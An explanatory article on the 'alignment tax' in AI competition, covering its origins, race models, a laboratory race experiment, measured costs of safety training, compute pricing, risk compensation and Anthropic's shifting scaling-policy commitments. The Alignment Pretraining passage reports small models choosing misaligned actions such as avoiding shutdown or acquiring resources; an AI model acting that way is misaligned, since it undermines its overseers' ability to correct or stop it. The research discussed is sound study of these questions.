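# The alignment tax in AI competition and governance

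## What the alignment tax is, and why competition is said to punish those who pay it

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, engineering time or computing power, or the loss in performance, that comes with building an AI system that tries to do what its makers intend instead of an equally useful one that may not. The term comes from AI safety research, and people who work on AI governance adopted it because AI developers compete. If aligned systems take more resources to build or arrive later, a developer who insists on them may lose to one who does not, and the world may end up running on the less careful developer's systems.

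The alignment tax can range from zero to total. If it is zero, an aligned system costs the same as an unaligned one and performs as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If it is total, aligning a system makes it useless. A developer can then only deploy an unaligned system or go without AI, so alignment is impossible in practice. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between.

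The form of the tax matters as well as its size. A chatbot that answers worse than its rivals loses customers, but a company that uses a model only internally, for safety research, can tolerate a large loss in performance because the model has no customers. A year's delay would still hurt that company if other systems became more capable in the meantime.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. Both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. One team hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence.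 Yudkowsky proposed that the careful team would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes one year, the careful one needs at least six more months; if the reckless project takes more than four years, the careful one needs at least two more years.

Yudkowsky's reasons come mostly from engineering. The careful team has to build monitoring tools, test for longer, wait for people to approve major steps, and turn down quick solutions whose workings nobody can inspect. Because it doesn't know in advance which part will fail, it has to over-engineer all of them. He also draws comparisons with other fields: NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and surgeons could work much faster on large plants if they were free to kill a tenth of them. These are decent grounds for expecting some tax, but the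 50% figure is a judgement about what usually happens when people demand high reliability from new technology, not a measurement.

The phrase *alignment tax* came two years later. Wiktionary traces its first recorded use to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Engineers soon used the phrase more narrowly, for the performance a language model loses in safety training, but they still worried about the strategic problem. Wiktionary also quotes a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted to avoid a tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

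Christiano's talk also separated reducing the tax from becoming able and willing to pay it, a division that most later discussion follows. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs and inferences people can read, or by finding ways to align the opaque systems that developers already build. A developer might pay the tax because it takes the danger seriously, or companies and governments might arrange for everyone to pay it. Research does not have to bring the tax down to zero, only to a level that the relevant developers will pay, and that level depends partly on what their rivals are doing.

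Christiano applies the tax only to alignment in a narrow sense, which is getting an AI to *try* to do what its operator wants. This is separate from competence, since an aligned assistant can still misread a request or botch a calculation. Fixing those errors also costs money, but every developer has a reason to spend it because customers want products that work. Competition becomes a problem when alignment requires spending that customers would not miss.

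### The argument from competition

The case that competition punishes those who pay the tax has four premises.

1. Aligning a system costs something.
2. Relative performance decides who wins, so it is not enough to build a good system if a rival builds a better one.
3. Part of the harm from an unaligned system falls on people other than its developer. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality.
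4. Rivals cannot bind one another to pay.

If all four premises hold, each developer does better by skimping on safety, whatever the others do, and they can all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. A race to the bottom occurs when rivals cut safety in turn because each fears losing to the others. The premise about binding matters because if every developer bore the same tax, none would lose ground to the others.

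Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave an influential version of the argument in 2020. He wrote that developers who believe they are in an intense winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners to develop and deploy sooner. He saw safety research and the management of competition as partial substitutes, since progress on either reduces the need for the other. He also called the race a structural risk, meaning that it is hard to identify one malicious actor or careless engineer whose better conduct would have averted the harm.

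Dafoe then extended the argument beyond safety. Wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, strong competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets. In the long run, he feared, competition could favour the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that had sacrificed the most, and so lock in bad values. He called this value erosion. This claim is much broader than the one about AI laboratories, and it needs case-by-case evidence that upholding the value in question reduces competitiveness.

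A small calculation shows what the narrower claim depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two labs have 100 units of resources each. One puts everything into performance, while the other spends 20 units on safety and has 80 left. Suppose first that the chance of winning is proportional to performance. The lab that pays the tax wins 80 times out of 180, or 44% of the time, which is hardly a disaster. Now suppose that small leads count for a great deal, and that the chance of winning is proportional to the tenth power of performance:

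$$P(\text{payer wins}) = \frac{80^{10}}{80^{10} + 100^{10}} \approx 10\%$$

If only one lab bears the tax, and the tax is 5 units instead of 20, that lab wins 49% of the time under mild competition and 37% under fierce competition. The small tax under fierce competition therefore lowers its chance of winning by about 13 percentage points, more than twice the drop from the large tax under mild competition. Whether a developer can bear the tax and still compete depends on both the size of the tax and the intensity of the competition. If both labs bear it, each wins half the time under either rule.

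The exponent changes competitive pressure, which Dafoe defines as the slope of the curve, or how much a little more investment in winning raises the chance of winning when the rival's investment is fixed. If two labs invest 100 units each, one more unit raises a lab's chance by a quarter of a percentage point under the proportional rule and by two and a half points under the tenth-power rule. The slope is zero if the contest is a lottery. Pressure is strongest between close rivals and nearly zero for a competitor far ahead or far behind. Under the tenth-power rule, a lab with 50 units against a rival's 100 would gain about a fiftieth of a point from one more unit, so it might as well spend that unit on safety.

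### Whether competition really neglects safety

In the comments under Dafoe's essay, one reader objected that competition does not always push companies to cut corners on safety. Buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety, and manufacturers advertise it. The commenter agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought this was entirely due to externalities. If an advanced AI could kill only its developers and their customers, the commenter argued, the market would deal with the problem.

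Another reader pointed out that seat belts took decades to become standard in cars. The commenter replied that when Ford offered them as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took them. On this view, manufacturers neglected seat belts because customers did not want them, and competition worked as it should.

Dafoe granted part of this, replying that competition will encourage safety if it helps a company win. But he had in mind the residual, the part of safety that doesn't also improve competitive performance. He was thinking of safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, rather than features that shoppers compare.

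The clarification rescues the argument but makes it close to a truism, since competitors can be expected to neglect residual safety if it is defined as the part that does not help anyone compete. The substantive question is then how large the residual is, which the definition does not settle. For AI there is reason to think it is not small. A customer can tell within minutes whether a model follows instructions, but has almost no way to tell whether it would behave badly in some rare situation that has not yet come up. Anything that makes hidden safety visible to buyers shrinks the residual, because competition then rewards some of that safety.

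Dafoe argued that a race can do damage even without externalities. As a contest intensifies, an individual can rationally take on more personal risk to keep up. He pointed to the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays what they bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. The bidders waste resources, and waste more when the prize is worth more, even though no bid harms a bystander. In the standard case of two equal bidders, their combined spending on average equals the full value of the prize. If contestants bid by taking risks with their own welfare, they take too much risk.

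The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Dafoe went on to identify an externality between the racers themselves. Whatever raises one racer's chance of winning lowers the other's, so racers put more into winning than would be best for them jointly. Dafoe and the commenter still differ over whether harm to outsiders is necessary for a race to produce too little safety. Dafoe is right in theory that it isn't, though such harm makes things worse and probably accounts for most of what is at stake with catastrophic risks.

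Formal models of the AI race go back to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who argued in 2016 that intense competition would lead developers to give up safety for speed. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes up, and considers a disaster that would harm the winner and the loser of the race equally. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following, so a worse potential disaster does not slow the race. This result assumes that somebody will deploy anyway, at the same risk. If one player's restraint could lead the other to hold back too, the size of the disaster would affect the choice.

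### A race in the laboratory

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. To gather some, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired them up, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and paid more that round. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending with each further round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

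Only players who won or tied for first place risked a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race but hurt no one else. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The design therefore comes close to the case that Dafoe and his commenter disagreed about, a race without harm to outsiders.

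The rules imply the following expected earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round of a race of average length:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do far better if both stay Safe. But each has a strong incentive to undercut the other. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never does, finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even where the maximum risk is 90%, that single choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player's expected earnings are about 99.

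The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results departed from their model's predictions. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is barely significant in a direct comparison and not significant in their regressions.

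The researchers stress findings from exploratory analysis they did after those failures. The best-supported finding is that players responded to each other. For someone who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But the estimate shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

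Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often. This is the result in the paper's title, but it is the weaker of the two findings, and the word "drives" overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is just significant in the full regression that accounts for first-round choices (p = 0.048), but not in the one that leaves them out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

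Another reading of the data is that a good part of the behaviour is noise. The Unsafe rate of 56% is close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce, and the researchers' model of competing strategies fits the results best when it allows players many arbitrary choices. But participants had passed a comprehension test, so they were not simply confused, and the link between their choices and the opponent's last move suggests that they were paying attention.

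Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, not only increase what risk-takers themselves stand to lose. This may well be right, but their experiment did not test it, because every pair raced under the same competitive rules and only the maximum risk varied. A direct test would vary the value of a small lead and measure how Unsafe play changes.

The experiment makes one part of the argument about real companies more believable, which is that people who are not especially fond of risk will often choose a dangerous option in a race, even when they alone bear the danger and both sides would gain from restraint. It cannot show how often a company would do so, because the participants were strangers playing for a bonus of at most £5, with no customers, regulators or staff to answer to and no reputation to lose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and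 colleagues, 2026), in which language models played the same game, states that the game does not model a real AI company in full and that its value lies in control. The experimenters fixed the two quantities on which the two-lab calculation depended, setting the progress lost by playing safe at half a step per round and giving the whole prize to whoever finished ahead, even by the smallest lead. The paper also found that presenting the task differently, with the rules unchanged, could alter the models' later choices, which is a reason not to read much into any particular rate of Unsafe play.

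## Making alignment cheaper, and whether that makes the race safer

If the safe choice in that experiment had moved players forward as fast as the unsafe one and paid as much, nobody would have had a reason to take the risk. This is the case for lowering the alignment tax. Even a developer who doubts the danger and distrusts its rivals will adopt a safety method without persuasion or force if it sacrifices neither speed nor profit. Reducing the tax therefore requires less of competitors than Christiano's other approach, getting them to pay it.

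The argument for making alignment cheaper works best where cost decides what a developer does. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2026) describes a "rushed reasonable developer" who shares safety researchers' worries but has a competitor close behind. This developer adopts the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, so cheaper methods lead to more safety. A company acting under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will instead choose measures that satisfy those people, and may pass over a cheap, effective method for one that is easier to explain or verify. Shlegeris expects both situations to occur and thinks the second is plausibly more important.

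### How large the tax is

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Their own technique, which produced InstructGPT by training the language model GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, seemed to have a low tax. The main training run used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. The training lowered scores on several public tests at first, but mixing in some of the original kind of training data recovered most of the loss.

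A few months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) had measured the tax of a much lighter method. The researchers showed a model 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before giving it a task. On two programming tests, the conversations lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the two largest. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse. The researchers cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

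These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern the part of alignment that helps sell a model. Customers wanted a model that follows instructions, and training on human ratings did more to make GPT-3 helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. But InstructGPT also followed bad instructions, and when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The low tax on making models follow instructions is therefore weak evidence about the tax on residual safety, the part of alignment that doesn't help a developer compete.

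In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. These made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, down from 45%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Average performance on seven tests of ability dropped by at most four percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the documents came only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could apply the method without starting again. However, these were small models answering multiple-choice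 questions, so the results are only weak evidence of how a capable system would behave when unmonitored.

Other recent figures vary widely with the model and with what researchers count as a loss. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Across 101 languages, Google's Gemma 4 lost 9.5 percentage points of linguistic accuracy, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 lost only 1. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) instead examines the tendency of trained models to give essentially the same answer every time, and reports an eightfold difference between two training recipes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

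That seems right for the methods people have tested. But none of these figures is for the strongest commercial models, and test scores don't measure the burdens Yudkowsky listed, such as longer testing and waiting for people to approve major steps. A developer in a close race may mind a three-month delay far more than a four-point drop on a benchmark.

### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

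If some safety measures stay expensive, a developer might use them only where they matter. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposed reserving costly, specialised AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe. Suppose that careful treatment costs ten times as much as ordinary treatment and that all tasks are otherwise equally expensive. Applied to every task, it raises the average cost by 900%. Applied to 1% of tasks, it raises the average by 9%:

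$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09$$

The money could pay for heavier monitoring, or for a different model that its makers have vetted more thoroughly or built to be easier to inspect.

This depends on finding the right 1% in advance, and Gooen suggests two ways to do it. Developers can learn which tasks are critical. Some are obvious, such as work on a company's live database rather than a copy on somebody's laptop. Developers can also route the dangerous steps through a narrow channel, much as firms let a few trusted employees handle the bank account and make everyone else file a request. In the comments, one reader asked "Top n% of what?" and noted that companies already screen every prompt for dangerous uses and put fewer controls on weaker models. Gooen answered that such screening mostly blocks plainly hazardous requests, like how to build a bomb, and does not make an agent more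 reliable on legitimate high-stakes work.

Sorting errors quickly reduce the savings. If a cautious filter flags 10% of tasks to catch the dangerous 1%, the average cost rises by 90% instead of 9%. A looser filter is cheaper but lets some dangerous tasks through to the ordinary agent. Leaving the choice to the AI creates a different problem, because higher costs can deter it from checking for danger. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic deployment decisions in which they could first look up safety evidence. They looked more often when the possible harm was severe and less often when looking cost more. Raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points, so they gave rather little weight to how likely the problem was.

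A harder problem is that Gooen counts frontier AI development among the critical tasks. For a company using AI agents to build its next model, that is a large share of the work and the share that decides the race. Concentrating the alignment tax on critical tasks makes it small for most customers of AI, but it may remain large for the developers whose competition is the concern. An unaligned system could also do damage during a task that nobody had flagged as critical.

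### Changing the price of computing

Governments and cloud providers have another lever, the price of the computing power that developers buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to see what happens to safety when that price changes. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

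Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing used for performance $p$ and safety $s$. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how fast each output grows with computing. Safety is expressed as odds, so if $s$ is 10, the odds are ten to one that this developer causes no disaster.

The size of the tax depends on $\theta$. When $\theta$ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. When it is negative, performance and safety go together, as they might for self-driving cars that nobody would buy unless they were safe. Even when $\theta$ is zero, some tax remains because computing power used for safety is not available for performance.

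The developers then compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, $q$, is its share of total performance, the milder of the two rules in the two-lab calculation. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount $d$. Writing $\sigma$ for the probability that no disaster happens and $r$ for the price of computing, a developer's expected payoff is

$$u = \sigma q - (1-\sigma)d - r(X_s + X_p)$$

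Any developer can cause the disaster in the main version of the model, but only the winner can in the alternative version. Because the equations have no neat solution, Jensen and colleagues searched by computer for equilibria, in which no developer gains by changing its own spending. They checked their four results at many settings but did not prove them.

The first result is that, for identical developers, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. (The paper's introduction states the condition in reverse, but the equations support this version.) This is because multiplying both inputs by $c$ multiplies the odds of no disaster by $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and that cheaper computing leads a developer to quadruple both inputs. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by $4^{0.25}$, or about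 1.41, so odds of 10 to 1 become about 14 to 1. If $\theta$ is 2, they are multiplied by $4^{-0.5}$, or 0.5, so 10 to 1 becomes 5 to 1. The developer's risk of disaster therefore falls from 9% to under 7% in the first case and rises from 9% to 17% in the second.

Nobody knows the value of $\theta$ for advanced AI. *Safety tax functions* helps us think about it by separating problems that can be solved once from ongoing ones such as computer security, where each advance in technology opens new lines of attack. If alignment resembles computer security, cheap computing is more likely to be harmful.

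The second result concerns a subsidy to a single developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because it leaves the rival with little chance of winning. For a leader with nine times its rival's performance, another 1% of performance would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of winning, so it loses little by spending its cheap computing on safety instead. A small subsidy leaves the rival in the race. Unless $\theta$ is low, the favoured developer then puts enough of its extra computing into performance to make its system less safe, and the rival may cut corners to keep up.

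This conclusion holds only if the prize has a fixed size. If greater performance is valuable in itself, the leader has a reason to keep pursuing it after the rival is gone. Redwood Research's post makes a similar point, that a developer with more capability to spare will spend more on safety, but cautions that advances leak to competitors through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. If the developer loses its lead this way, the lead does not relieve much competitive pressure.

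Jensen and colleagues' other two results concern which developer to help when only a modest subsidy is available. If one developer is better at producing performance and the tax is high, it is better to help that developer than the weaker one, although at the highest values of $\theta$ in their example it is best to help neither. If the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because falling further behind would push it to neglect safety.

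In the model, subsidising the more careful developer (the one who believes safety is hard to achieve) is reliably wise only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost free. When their beliefs differ less, the subsidy can backfire because the less careful developer takes more risks to catch up, whereas the careful one would have taken fewer risks in the same position. In a short summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concluded that price changes alone do not look especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably do much better.

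### Risk compensation

The strongest objection to relying on a lower alignment tax is that developers may respond with risk compensation, taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe applied this idea to AI in their 2022 safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation, a group that models AI competition, turned into a web app. In the model, developers choose among combinations of safety and performance. A breakthrough in alignment makes a system of any given performance safer. But a more powerful system that used to be too dangerous then becomes tolerable, and a developer who wants to win switches to it. Seat belts and bicycle helmets, as Modeling Cooperation points out, usually keep part of their benefit despite such behaviour, but competition between AI developers can eliminate the safety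 benefit of a breakthrough.

A stripped-down example, simpler than the authors' model, shows how. Two developers each choose a level of performance, and each one's chance of causing a disaster is $k$ times that level. The chance of winning is proportional to performance, and a disaster by either destroys the prize. The first developer therefore maximises

$$(1 - kp_1)(1 - kp_2)\,\frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

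When both do this, each raises its performance until $kp = 1/3$. Halving $k$ makes every system half as dangerous, and both developers respond by doubling performance, which leaves the risk where it was. Only relative performance wins the prize, so neither of them even gains an advantage. The outcome changes if there is a ceiling that performance cannot exceed, here set at 40:

| Risk per unit of performance ($k$) | Performance, no ceiling | Each developer's risk | Performance, ceiling of 40 | Each developer's risk |
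|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 33% | 33 | 33% |
| 0.9% | 37 | 33% | 37 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 33% | 40 | 20% |

With the ceiling, the small breakthrough achieves nothing and the large one cuts the risk. The web app shows the same pattern. The ceiling, called a performance boundary, is the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, so a developer already there cannot trade new safety for more performance. Safety research may therefore do the most good when developers care little about safety, because careless developers are the ones likely to be at the boundary. The modellers concede that a breakthrough might also help researchers push the boundary outwards, which would let developers trade away some of the added safety again. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the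 winner. The modellers consider that highly unlikely in practice.

A net increase in risk happens more easily in a related model of rival states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the version it has or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. The winner loses nothing, each state loses 1 in a disaster, and the defeated state loses an amount between 0 and 1. The paper calls this last amount enmity, and it measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

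In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available to each state carries a risk of more than about 20%, neither uses it, and they deploy a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Under their rules and settings, if safety research lowers the risk from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states now use the most powerful versions, which they had been avoiding. If further research lowers the risk to 5%, the chance of disaster falls back to about 5%. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon.

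Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it makes safety research less likely to backfire. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy their most dangerous systems, so a safety improvement encourages less additional recklessness. A state that is far behind, or not very hostile, waits until it catches up before using the risky technology. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind uses it anyway, and the shared danger then falls if that state draws level. Fernández Domingos and Han saw a weak version of this among players who had fallen behind. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh also links lower danger to more racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises that model as showing that low risk keeps two firms racing perpetually and high risk rules that out.

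In theoretical models, risk compensation could cancel the benefit of a lower alignment tax, but nobody has observed AI companies compensating in this way. The race experiment offers a rough check, because different groups faced different levels of danger. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate of 56% had about a 50% chance of a setback when the maximum risk was 90%, and about 34% when it was 60%. To cancel that improvement, players in the safer group would have had to choose Unsafe 84% of the time, but they chose it no more often than the others. Full compensation is therefore not automatic, although strangers playing for a few pounds may well respond less to such differences than a company with a risk department would.

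*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, only cautious labs will adopt the extra safeguards that researchers recommend. Those labs would slow down, reckless labs would pull ahead, and the leading lab would end up more reckless than it would have been without the research. The author admits that the weakest premise is perhaps that caution slows a lab down. The argument also applies much more to research that adds burdensome new safeguards than to research that reduces the burden of those cautious labs already use, since a lighter burden lets those labs keep up.

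## Company safety policies and the race to the top

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, bases its strategy on the assumption that a cautious lab can influence others. The fear that cautious labs will slow down while reckless ones pull ahead assumes that they can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the frontier can start a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards because customers, staff, the public or lawmakers reward the developer that goes first. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the upward pull is strong and that people underestimate it.

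### How one company's caution might spread

Safety practices spread most directly when companies are rewarded for them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many of them joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story, but it is believable if skilled researchers are scarce and care how their employer behaves.

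This channel works only if people want the safety in question, can see it, and offer enough in return to cover the tax. Researchers can judge safety better than customers can, because they can evaluate a technical report and ask friends inside the company. They can also withdraw what they offer in return. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its shares began trading in November, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began.

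Companies can also copy each other's safeguards. A safeguard usually costs less to copy than to invent, and one that every company adopts puts none of them at a disadvantage. This requires the first developer to publish the method and the others to adopt its substance. Announcing a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of the original, and that some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks.

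It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. OpenAI credits the idea in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so some companies might have followed METR's proposal even without Anthropic's example. A policy document is also about the easiest thing for a rival to copy. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded "somewhat limited substantive uptake at other companies" in an exchange that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026.

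The third channel is law. Legislators can more easily mandate a practice once a company has shown it is feasible, and several governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But someone in government must want the rule, and inspectors must be able to check whether companies obey it. Anthropic says that government action has been slow and that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

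All three channels depend on what outsiders can see, such as a published policy or a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is dangerous, and Anthropic has found this difficult even with full access to its models. They pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high, though, and stronger models are available by the time a longer laboratory study ends. If a developer can't tell how dangerous its model is, customers can hardly reward it for making the model safer. A race to the top should therefore improve visible precautions most and leave much of the remaining risk unchanged.

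Amodei also acknowledges that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. Nobody can check that directly without knowing how the industry would have behaved if Anthropic hadn't existed. CA23 (2026), in a long critique on the forum LessWrong titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, does grant that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

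### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy tied levels of capability to levels of protection. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger defences against misuse and theft. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

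Williams and Freund trace the exceptions to Anthropic's promise through successive versions of the policy. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic could lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection.

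In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations alone. In the policy, Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem among competing developers. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

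The timing suggests that Anthropic accepted the alignment tax while it was moderate and withdrew the promise before the tax became very large. Anthropic says it put the protections for its current models in place at "reasonable costs". The next steps looked far more expensive. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, as Williams and Freund stress.

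They also report a second justification, about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. More generally, committing to a heavy alignment tax once a danger is discovered can discourage a company from discovering it.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises that apply only under stated conditions about rivals. It describes three situations:

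| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | When it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary | When one of them can't make the argument, or the evidence is weak |
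| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | When matching it would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor |

The policy spells out an end only for the first promise. The other two endings follow from the conditions.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

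Anthropic promises to accept an alignment tax in the form of delay when it is in the lead, but only within the limits of that lead. A six-month lead could allow a delay of somewhat less than six months. Anthropic would then be delaying when competitive pressure is weakest and delay hurts it least. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, in which case the promise would produce a delay of a few weeks at most. The promise applies only once Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor is near, but ends when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

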